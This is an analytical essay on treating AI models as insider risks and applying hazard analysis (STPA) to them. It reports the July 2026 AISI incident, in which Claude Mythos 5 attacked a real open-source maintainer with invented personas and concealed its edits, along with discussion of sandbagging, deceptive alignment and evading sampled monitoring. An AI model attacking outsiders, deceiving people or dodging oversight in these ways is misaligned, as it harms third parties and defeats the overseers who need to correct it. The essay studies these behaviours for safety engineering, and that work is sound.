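EDF, which runs France's nuclear power stations, told the BEA how it handles similar risks. Police check the records of nuclear workers, and company doctors assess them physically and psychologically every six months to two years. If a worker's internal medical certificate lapses, their electronic access card stops working. EDF offers anyone who becomes unfit another job on the same salary, so workers lose little by reporting an illness. Its doctors were confident they would hear about unfit employees, based on small teams and a willingness to report rather than a measured failure rate.

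The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons is stricter than the cockpit rule. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each person must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. A flight attendant in a cockpit can open the door but may not notice that a pilot has selected the wrong altitude.

An inspector can verify many of these precautions, for example by trying an expired access card or checking that two people are present. It is much harder to estimate how likely a particular employee is to turn against the plant.

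### Treating an AI model as an insider

Apollo Research wants the US government to treat AI models in sensitive work as potential insider risks. According to its paper *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. Models already have such access, since the US military uses them on classified networks. As evidence that models could misuse it, Apollo cites experiments in which they attempted sabotage or blackmail, or tried to copy themselves elsewhere, though it acknowledges that they may not behave this way in ordinary use. Most US insider rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models.

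Apollo's definition, like that of a Byzantine fault, covers a code reviewer that misses a flaw as well as one that hides it, so the waterworks could take precautions without knowing the motive. Apollo recommends testing a model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if the model evades both. It also recommends that agencies decide in advance what behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access.

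Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, reach a similar position from personnel security, the field that deals with untrustworthy employees. They classify insiders by how intentional their actions are, how far an outsider directs them, how well they conceal what they do, when they turned against the organisation, and how much access they have. Because the classification separates intent from outside influence, it can represent a model that acts on a goal of its own, which the 2004 taxonomy cannot. Martin and Mercer doubt that misleading output from today's models amounts to scheming, because the models lack consciousness. But they allow that intentional behaviour, in their sense, could emerge without anyone designing or requesting it.

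The comparison works best for access. A firewall that keeps strangers out does not stop an insider, whether human or AI. Martin and Mercer warn of *privilege creep*, the gradual accumulation of access rights, and suggest that a model might persuade a manager to grant it more access by claiming to need it for its job. The waterworks could let its reviewer read programs but not change them, and have an engineer check each program before release. These limits would reduce the possible damage whatever the model's motive.

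### Where the comparison breaks down

Apollo calls the risk from AI insiders "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk humans pose. This is plausible for some kinds of harm, such as leaking a document, but many precautions would work differently.

A second pilot offers protection partly because the two pilots are different people. Germanwings employed about 780 flight crew, and the co-pilot's illness did not make the others dangerous. Copies of one AI model share their dispositions, so using one to check another is like putting the same pilot in both seats. The 1 per cent rule assumes that the second pilot fails one time in a hundred. With copies, that rate would rise towards certainty, and the hundredfold allowance would disappear. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other. This should help, but Kim and colleagues found that different models often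 give the same wrong answer, so they would probably be less independent than two pilots.

Background checks on an applicant's criminal record, past jobs and debts have no direct equivalent for a model either, as Martin and Mercer accept. They suggest rough substitutes: a developer's published description of the model, an examination of its training data, and a register of past wrongdoing that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep. But people build up most of their record in ordinary life, whereas a new model's record consists largely of test results, which it could distort if it recognised the tests. A model that has been in wide use for a year has a much longer record than any employee, but an update can change its behaviour and make that record less relevant.

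EDF's approach to honesty is also difficult to copy. The company can remove a reason to hide an illness by protecting the worker's salary. But if a model hides a goal because its developers would train the goal away, it is unclear what they could offer in return for disclosure, since they do want to remove the goal.

In other ways, a developer has far more power over a model than an airline has over a pilot. Developers can put copies of the model in the same situation thousands of times, change one detail at a time, examine the model's internal activity and retrain it. Nobody could replay the Germanwings flight to see what the co-pilot would have done if the captain had stayed in the cockpit. A developer who successfully retrained the waterworks' code reviewer could correct every copy at once, whereas an airline has to assess its pilots one by one. But if the retraining only appeared to work,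 every copy would keep withholding the defects it found.

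## The July 2026 incident in a UK government test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI later replayed the attack with details changed. These replays are the most thorough attempt so far to find out whether a system failed on purpose in a setting that wasn't built to provoke such a failure.

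### What the model did

AISI had given the model a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the player breaks into a purpose-built network to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs at such exercises. AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most they could do. The public cannot use the models in this configuration.

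In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, a model acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to an open-source project. It researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several people to pressure one of them into approving it. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

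The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. But AISI concedes that in several cases the attempt failed only because people were vigilant.

### Replaying the attack

During the exercise, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if the organisers had made them up. It might therefore have attacked them because it mistakenly believed they weren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

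A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically has it summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications. Some gave evidence that the maintainer was an ordinary person with no link to the exercise. Others stated outright that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people. The researchers then had the model resume its task with a simulator in place of the internet, 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

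The researchers also questioned the model directly in the same situations. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, the model usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 clarifications in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only made preparations. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three runs out of 25.

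Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But the result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in only three models, including Mythos 5. A question that mentions harm may prompt a more cautious answer.

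To find out whether the July attack was a one-off, the researchers also built 100 simulated exercises, each with a stated target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of its runs. The figure was 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 per cent or less for the other four models.

### The case for a configuration fault

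If AISI had blocked internet access, the model could not have reached the maintainer. AISI also admits that in a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the intended scope. Nobody was watching the runs live, and general network monitoring raised the alarm.

AISI had chosen the open connection, though, so under the 2004 dependability taxonomy it was a bad decision rather than a malfunction. The configuration also doesn't explain why the models behaved so differently. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44. Some of those five may have been less capable. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

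The first corrective actions AISI announced were those for a configuration fault: finer control over network access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. These measures would work whatever caused the model to attack.

### The case for an inadequate specification

AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against people or deceiving anyone. It had not thought such instructions necessary for models trained to behave well. The rules listed a few parts of the test network as out of bounds but did not mention the outside world, and the prompt encouraged the model to keep trying different methods if the first one failed. In ISO 21448's terms, this looks like an insufficiency of specification.

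The replays support this view up to a point, since an explicit prohibition a few lines long reduced the attacks from 25 runs in 25 to three. But one of the 16 clarifications had already placed the maintainer outside the authorised targets, and the model attacked anyway. A specification that works only when it names the victim and forbids the attack is of little use, because nobody can list everyone on the internet whom a model might attack.

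Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such rules usually appear in the main instructions, not in a summary of earlier work, so a prohibition in the main instructions might be more effective. An engineer who accepts this classification would rewrite those instructions to forbid everything except the named targets, then measure how often the model still disobeys. If it disobeyed three times in 25, the engineer would need to add a network block as well.

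### The case for foreseeable misuse

An incident like this was foreseeable. On 21 July, four days before the first of the 19 actions, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI accepts that it judged the risk of open internet access tolerable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

"Misuse" fits less well, because in ISO 21448 it refers to human behaviour. AISI was a trusted tester using the model with the developers' knowledge, and none of its staff asked for an attack on the project. Stretching the term to cover running a powerful model without its filters would make every test of maximum capability misuse.

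The classification draws attention to who may run models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models this way. These requirements would reduce the number of places where an attack could start, but would not make the model less likely to attempt one.

### The case for a purposeful act

The July attack fits the working definition of failing on purpose fairly well. The agent invented several supporters for a code change, which makes sense only as a way to get the change accepted. AISI concluded that the agent acted this way to complete its task, and that nobody had instructed it to deceive.

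Mythos 5 kept attacking even in replays where it answered that the maintainer was real, so the attack did not depend on believing otherwise. This makes it hard to accept the main counterargument, that the model may have mistaken real people for characters in a game, where deceiving them would be fair play.

The same replays raise a different doubt, however. One of the clarifications stated that the attack would not lead to the flag. If Mythos 5 was attacking only to get the flag, it should then have stopped, but it continued. Perhaps training had given it a habit of continuing with any approach it had started, which would fall outside the definition. Or it may have discounted the clarification. When the researchers questioned it after each step of these runs, it answered more and more often that the attack was helping with the task.

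On balance, the 100 simulated exercises suggest that Mythos 5 was acting purposefully. When it failed to complete an attack in these exercises, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. One would expect a system that selects means to an end to abandon a plan because it won't work. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from the model's own reasoning.

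It is less clear that the model was scheming. Balesni and colleagues' definition of scheming requires an objective that the developers did not intend. Mythos 5 used unintended means, but it was pursuing the flag that AISI had told it to find. The deception AISI describes was also aimed at outsiders rather than the testers. "Purposeful" is a better label because it doesn't require a secret goal.

This classification implies that the model itself needs to change. AISI (2026) treats the incident partly as a failure of alignment, meaning the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task, but they had no access to the training data. If they are right, better instructions and a closed network would contain the tendency, but the model would still have it in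 the next task.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four similar cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during Anthropic's own capture-the-flag exercises. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In AISI's test, by contrast, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.

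The four models went wrong in different ways:

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated, despite clear evidence to the contrary.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
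- An internal research model decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised that this was wrong.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has examined this case in less depth.

Anthropic's replays distinguished cases that a single class would have grouped together. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions would probably have helped. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour as the evidence of a real environment grew, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's retreat was partly luck. It continued the attack in most of the replays, so an investigator who had only the original run would have given it too much credit.

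Anthropic attributes the first three incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four. In the July incident at AISI, the model also had no goal beyond the assigned task, but it did conceal things. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's later assessment found severe overreach and dishonesty.

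Concealment is useful evidence because investigators can see it in a model's actions, without relying on the model's explanations. Editing a post after a challenge shows that the model was responding to the risk of discovery, which is evidence of strategy. It does not show that the model thought the challenger was a real person, since it might also try to deceive someone it believed was imaginary. Investigators need separate evidence to establish what the model had concluded about its victims.

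### How far to trust the model's own account

The most direct evidence on that question is what Mythos 5 wrote when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real. It often argued that the situation was simulated, and they catalogued 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial.

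All the invalid arguments that the researchers found favoured a simulation, the conclusion that would make the attack acceptable. A model that was merely bad at weighing evidence would presumably make mistakes in the other direction too. Mythos 5 also produced more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which counts against a performance insufficiency. The arguments became more frequent as the attack went on, and the researchers used another model, Claude Opus 5, to assess whether new information could explain the increase. According to Opus 5, what Mythos 5 had seen pointed away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and towards a link in only one run.

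Järviniemi and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, probably aimed at finishing the task. Anthropic found something similar in its own incident. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw one result at a time, without the history of the attack, were much more likely to read that result as a sign that the system was real. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

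So the written reasoning is informative, but an investigator shouldn't assume it is accurate. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors, which check a model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Questioning the model separately also has a weakness, because Mythos 5 answered correctly about the harm but its answers did not predict what it would do.

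Replays are stronger evidence because they measure behaviour, but they depend on the model believing the edited situation is real. In 89 per cent of the simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the July attack. Newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so the replays cannot establish that their training has improved.

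### Reports from ordinary use

Sceptics argue that researchers read too much into such behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues summarise their complaints that some experiments encourage a model to act badly or play an evil AI, that many produce anecdotes instead of testing a hypothesis, and that a model that can scheme when prompted may have no tendency to do so. This criticism only partly applies to the July incident, because AISI was testing hacking skill and had not set out to provoke deception. But the test was still an artificial contest, and the prompt was flawed in some runs.

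*Scheming in the wild*, their own study, tries to avoid the problem by collecting cases from everyday use. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a screenshot or a shared conversation, and used words suggesting misbehaviour or shock. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A fast language model discarded about 95 per cent of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. A score of 5 meant that scheming or related conduct was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. 895 posts scored 5 or higher, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

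Nearly three quarters of the incidents, 516, scored 5. One scored 8 and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring case, a maintainer of a popular programming library rejected a change proposed by an agent, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not ask for anything like this.

To check the scoring, two people rated 52 of the posts. They agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the scoring scale is usable, but not that the verdicts are correct, because the people and the model were all interpreting the same screenshots.

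Some of the cases are open to the sceptics' objection. The study lists as strategic deception an incident in which a coding agent twice told its user that it had saved some files when it had not, but an agent that had lost track of its own actions would say the same. In several other cases, part of the evidence is that the AI "admitted" its deceit when the user confronted it. *Did you lie?* found that ordinary models also confess to things they have not done. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the more severe harms in their collection, such as deleted databases, may have resulted from poor understanding of instructions.

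Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the five months, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. But more people were using AI agents by the end, and the study has no count of the interactions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show whether models became more inclined to misbehave. It also found no sandbagging, which it attributes to sandbagging being something that happens in tests. The collection is a good source of cases to investigate, but for most of them nobody has run the replays that would establish a purpose.

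### Classifying an incident before the motive is known

There is a reasonable case for waiting before concluding that the system failed on purpose. A premature conclusion could lead a developer to retrain a model when the problem was a bad prompt. It would also add to incident databases the kind of over-interpretation that sceptics complain about.

But the wait can be long. AISI published its first account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, with a list of changes to its networks and monitoring. Its findings on the model's reasoning followed on 23 October, and even then Järviniemi and colleagues wrote only that Mythos 5 "likely" engages in motivated reasoning. Very few organisations could match this investigation, which drew on the full transcripts, the model's unabridged reasoning and the developer's cooperation.

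Classifying an incident early from an assumed motive is no better. On 30 July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning referred to the targets as simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said. A company that had ended its investigation in July would have repaired the network without changing the model.

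Investigators should therefore be able to classify an incident before reaching a finding on intent, and to record more than one cause. Open internet access, missing instructions and the model's own tendencies all contributed to the July attack, and each needs its own fix. The first entry can record what people can observe: what the system did, which protections failed, and whether the system concealed anything. A separate entry for purpose should start as "not established" and list the evidence so far. While that entry remains open, investigators should preserve the exact model and its inputs, and should not treat the model's explanation as conclusive.

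The waterworks could follow this procedure after a flood, when its only evidence is the report of "no defects". It could tighten its checks on the reviewer immediately, then give a copy of the reviewer the same pump program with a release date several months away and see whether the copy reports the defect missing from the first report.

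## STPA, a hazard analysis that does not ask about intent

Investigators can make repairs after an accident without settling whether it was intentional. Engineers trying to prevent an accident can use *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a hazard analysis that looks for inadequate control instead of broken parts, and complete most of it without knowing whether a person or a system would want the accident to happen. They start from a state the system must never reach and work back to the decisions that could lead to it.

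STPA rests on a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed in the early 2000s. Older methods such as fault tree analysis treat an accident as a chain of failures, but things can also go wrong when nothing has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with anti-theft devices. The devices worked as designed and disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, including rental cars carried on ferries. Those cars could not drive off at the port, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

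### The parts of a control loop

Analysts who use STPA draw a system as a set of control loops. At the waterworks, the program that runs the pump is the *controller*, and the pump and tank are the *controlled process*. Switching the pump off is a *control action*, and the sensor's reading is *feedback*. The controller also has a *process model*, its picture of what it controls, which here is the stored water level. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, describes the process model as the controller's beliefs and distinguishes it from the control algorithm, the rule that turns those beliefs into actions.

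When the sensor cable comes loose, the rule to stop at 90 per cent is still sound and the pump would still respond to a command. The error is in the process model, which shows the tank as 60 per cent full when it is nearly full.

A controller can also be a person or an organisation, and one controller can be part of the process that another controls. For example, a manager directs the engineers who write the program that runs a pump. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow in a diagram of these controllers shows only that a command or report can be sent. The recipient may ignore the command, and the report may be false. An AI model that disobeys or lies therefore fits into the diagram without a category of its own.

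### The code reviewer in four steps

Suppose the waterworks applies STPA to the release of new pump programs, which its AI model reviews. The analysts begin with the losses to prevent, here injury to workers and damage to the building, and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than IEC 61508 does, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside the system. One hazard here is that the waterworks pumps water into a full tank. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to leave causes out at this stage, so "the reviewer conceals a defect" would not count as a hazard. It is only one way for the tank to overflow, and starting from it might lead the analysts to overlook others. The analysts then restate the hazard as a constraint on the whole system: the waterworks must not pump water into a full tank.

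The next step is to draw the control structure. A release engineer decides whether a new program goes to the pumps. The engineer also gives the AI reviewer its files and can stop using it. As feedback, the engineer receives the reviewer's reports and its scores on planted flaws. The engineer uses these to form a process model, which includes the beliefs that the program is sound and that the reviewer reports the defects it finds.

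In the third step, the analysts take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the release of a program, they might write:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The engineer does not release a repair for a known defect |
| The controller takes it | The engineer releases a program that keeps the pump running when the level sensor goes silent |
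| The controller takes it too early, too late or out of order | The engineer releases a program before the review is complete |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | Does not apply to a single act, but the engineer could end a supervised trial too soon |

The fourth step is to explain how an unsafe action could come about, or how a safe one could fail to have its effect. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set out four questions for this, which they take from Thomas. Applied to the waterworks, the questions lead to scenarios such as these:

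- The engineer has correct feedback but acts unsafely. The reviewer reports the flaw, and the engineer releases the program anyway to meet a deadline.
- The engineer acts unsafely because the feedback is wrong, late or missing. The reviewer reports "no defects".
- The engineer makes the right decision, but the command does not get through. The engineer blocks the release, and the distribution software sends the program out regardless.
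- The command gets through, but the process does not respond as expected. The pump's computer accepts a corrected program and continues to run the old one.

All four histories of the false report, from the server's memory error to deliberate concealment, lead to the same scenario. Each time, the engineer wrongly believes that the program is sound. The analysts can list all four causes without deciding which is the most plausible, because each gives the engineer the same need for evidence that does not come from the reviewer. The analysis then yields:

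- *Unsafe control action:* The engineer releases a program that keeps the pump running when the level sensor goes silent.
- *Safety constraint:* The engineer must not release a program until it has stopped a pump on a test rig with the sensor cable unplugged.

A constraint that only prohibited releasing flawed programs would be useless to an engineer who did not know about the flaw. Testing the program on the rig reveals the flaw regardless of what the reviewer did.

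### Deception as a mistaken belief

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of loop to AI systems in general, with a human controller and a controlled process that contains an AI. For each part of the loop, they consider how an advanced AI could cause trouble there, and they collect the results in a table of prompts for analysts.

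They describe deceptive alignment mainly as an error in the human controller's process model. The controller believes that pre-release tests confirmed the AI is aligned. In fact, the AI recognised its situation and behaved well for strategic reasons, and it pursues its real objective when detection is unlikely.

Barrett and colleagues treat sandbagging similarly. In their scenario, the controller underestimates what the AI can do and relies on safeguards meant for a weaker system. The AI may have sandbagged in its tests, or it may have developed new abilities that the controller did not know about. A single scenario covers both causes because the safeguards are too weak in either case.

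This approach is useful because it directs attention to the evidence for a belief. The waterworks may be unable to find out whether its reviewer is dishonest, but it can ask why the engineer trusts the reviewer to report everything it finds. If the only reason is a good score on planted flaws, the engineer can see that the evidence is weak.

An AI can also help keep the controller's belief wrong by distorting the feedback. Barrett and colleagues imagine an intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags bomb threats. People check the agent by sampling both flagged and unflagged conversations. An agent that could predict which conversations they would sample might behave well on those and ignore threats in others. It might also alter the record of a conversation to make its decision look correct. One source of feedback, information about bomb threats from elsewhere, is harder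 for the agent to influence.

The same framework covers disobedience with a good motive. In one scenario, the controller orders the agent to flag every message containing a certain term. The agent works out that this would swamp the staff with false alarms and does not comply. The controller sees only that the agent has ignored an order, and may force a correction that makes the agency more likely to miss a bomb. Barrett and colleagues again locate the fault in the controller's understanding of the agent, even though the agent disobeyed on purpose.

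They examined only one simple control structure, in which people directly oversee a process that contains an AI. They left out groups of AI agents, automated controllers, and AI that assists the human controller. The last exclusion could matter to the waterworks, because its reviewer advises the engineer and might count as such an assistant, depending on how the analysts draw the diagram.

The analysis also covers only the operating phase. But a model would become deceptively aligned during training, and sandbagging happens in tests, many of them before release. The table therefore covers how both affect the people who operate the system, but not the earlier control loop in which developers train and test it.

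Barrett and colleagues also do not address alignment itself, meaning how to give a model the right goals, though their framework might help someone oversee a model with the wrong ones. They leave open whether it would apply to AI far more capable than today's. They point out that engineers already use STPA on organisations, whose members can be deceptive too, but concede that AI deception may differ in speed and scale. If people could not control a very advanced AI at all, no control structure would work. They answer that the analysis could still be worthwhile if it persuaded the designers not to build the system.

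### A trial on an AI company's research agent

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) worked through all four steps for a company that uses an AI agent in its own research. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and it has access to confidential code and the internet. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then concentrated on the loss of intellectual property and the hazard of the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. After drawing the control structure, Mylius selected four unsafe control actions and looked for their causes.

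Mylius found causes in the technology, the people, day-to-day operations and the organisation, and concluded that an unstructured analysis might miss some of them. AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but according to Mylius they do not describe a systematic way of identifying hazards.

This is modest evidence for STPA. Mylius started from a published sketch of a safety case that its writers had not intended to be exhaustive, so it was bound to have gaps. No other team analysed the same agent without STPA, and Mylius does not claim that a different structured method would have missed these causes. Evidence from outside AI is more favourable. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented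 at least four major incidents. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA identified all the causes that older methods did, and many more, in every comparison. But they developed STPA, and the comparisons they have in mind did not involve a system trying to evade the analysis.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three other AI systems, including a program that predicts sepsis in premature babies and an image generator. They found that STPA's main concepts and steps applied with only a few adaptations.

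### The case for ignoring the motive

The motive is often the hardest thing to establish about a false report. AISI investigated the July attack at length and still reached only a tentative finding about the model's reasoning. A waterworks has little reason to wait for an explanation of its reviewer's false report if it can keep the tank from overflowing without one. A float switch that cuts the power at 95 per cent prevents the overflow without that explanation, and so does a person who watches the tank.

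William Young and Nancy Leveson developed this argument for computer security, in a version of the method called STPA-Sec. Analysts may never be able to determine the intent of whoever caused a loss, so Young and Leveson propose concentrating on what the designers can control. Analysts begin with the losses they cannot accept and look for weaknesses in the system that could lead to them, instead of listing possible attackers and guessing what each might try. A protection against such a weakness also works against attackers nobody thought of, including insiders.

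A military crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one and shoots it down has a wrong process model. The crew would fire whether it had lost a signal by accident or an enemy had sent a false one, and a reliable second way to identify aircraft would help in both cases.

Users of STPA-Sec follow the ordinary STPA method until the last step, when they add deliberate actions to the possible causes. The hazard analysis in *SAFE and Secure* similarly separates an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause, so that one list of effects can cover both faults and attacks. Engineers who design for Byzantine failures likewise assume that a faulty part may do anything, whatever the reason.

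STPA-Sec has a practical advantage over the functional safety standards for an AI model that fails on purpose. Under those standards, the safety and security teams can each treat such a failure as outside their scope. With STPA-Sec, both teams work from the same losses and control structure, and their analysis still includes a false report from the reviewer even if there is no intruder.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI developer whose own staff use an AI coding agent, relying on published descriptions of such companies. One unsafe control action is that the safety team shuts the agent down too late, after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because an alert waits in a queue or because the rules for approving a shutdown take too long to follow. They assume that a person reviews an interaction about half an hour after it ends. Shortening that delay would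 help whether the agent causes harm by mistake or on purpose.

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, another method for analysing whole systems, which deals less easily with bad intent than STPA does. It traces how small variations in everyday work can combine to cause an accident. They acknowledge that it assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and that an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors would violate this assumption.

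### Feedback from the adversary

A constraint is useful only if the controller can tell when to act on it. Carlucci and colleagues sensibly propose that if a model's abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle, the company must detect the mismatch and then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. But a company learns about a model's abilities largely from the model's performance, so successful sandbagging would keep the company from detecting the mismatch.

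Defenders of STPA can reply that the method already allows for false feedback, because one of the four questions about causes covers it. A team that takes that question seriously will look for a source of information that the AI cannot influence. AISI's network monitoring, for example, did not depend on the model's own reports. The waterworks can use a test rig or a float switch.

The reply works well for physical dangers, but less well when the company has to measure the model itself. A physical sensor such as a float switch can't detect that a model has become able to break into a hospital's network. The company can retrain the model on the test task or examine its internal activity, but in the auditing game both methods also gave misleading results for some harmless models.

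Another difference from an ordinary control loop is that an AI may have a process model of its controller, as Barrett and colleagues note, whereas a water tank has no model of the program that controls it. If the engineer always checks the reviewer's work on Mondays, the reviewer could learn to be honest only on Mondays. The engineer can counter this by making the checks unpredictable. Suppose the engineer thoroughly examines a tenth of the programs, chosen at random only after the reviewer has delivered its verdicts. If the reviewer has concealed defects in ten programs, the engineer has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of examining at least one of them. But if it has concealed a defect in only one, that program has a 90 per cent chance of escaping the check.

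So the reviewer's motive matters more for some constraints than for others. The engineer can rely on the float switch without knowing the reviewer's goals, because the switch works without the reviewer's cooperation. A rule that the reviewer must report every defect it finds is harder to verify because it depends on that cooperation. The engineer has to determine whether the reviewer missed an unreported defect or concealed it, and planted flaws alone cannot show which. STPA can lead the engineer to write down the rule, but it does not supply a test that a deceptive reviewer would be certain to fail.

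### Scenarios that nobody thinks of

The constraint about the test rig exists only because somebody thought of a silent sensor. A programmer who had thought of it would have added the missing check, leaving no flaw to conceal. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts, working from the same documents, would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. Barrett and colleagues say they know of no hazard analysis that can guarantee to find everything.

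Such gaps are more dangerous when the system may be an adversary. In an ordinary machine, a rare combination of circumstances that analysts overlooked causes harm only if it occurs by chance. A capable model trying to get around its safeguards could search for such a combination, and it might be better at this than the analysts.

Supporters of STPA answer that its structure makes omissions easier to see. For example, an analyst who works through all four ways an action can be unsafe is unlikely to forget actions that come too late. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to develop scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check completeness and find gaps. Mylius argues that it is hard even to verify what analysts have covered when their method is unsystematic. These are good reasons to prefer STPA to brainstorming, but the structure prompts analysts to consider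 late actions only in general. They still have to imagine the circumstances in which a late action would be dangerous.

A better answer is that some protections make missing a lower-level cause less serious. If a float switch enforces the constraint on the whole system, the waterworks' analysts do not need to anticipate a loose cable, a frozen sensor or a lying reviewer. This favours protections close to the hazard over attempts to anticipate everything the model might do. For many harms from AI, though, there is no single device that close to the loss.

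Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the work, letting a company examine many more scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues used one instance of a model to propose causes for each unsafe control action and another to group the causes. They caution that this can skew which scenarios people consider. A company that feared scheming would have another reason for care, because the model under assessment, or a copy of it, should not decide which ways of evading control go on the list.

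### No estimate of likelihood

STPA lists things that could go wrong but doesn't estimate how probable each one is. A waterworks with money for either a float switch or a second reviewer can't tell from the list which would remove more risk, and a regulator can't tell whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

Leveson and Thomas defend the omission. Like Khlaaf, they reject failure probabilities for software, and they also reject them for people. Even for hardware, the estimates can be falsely reassuring. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

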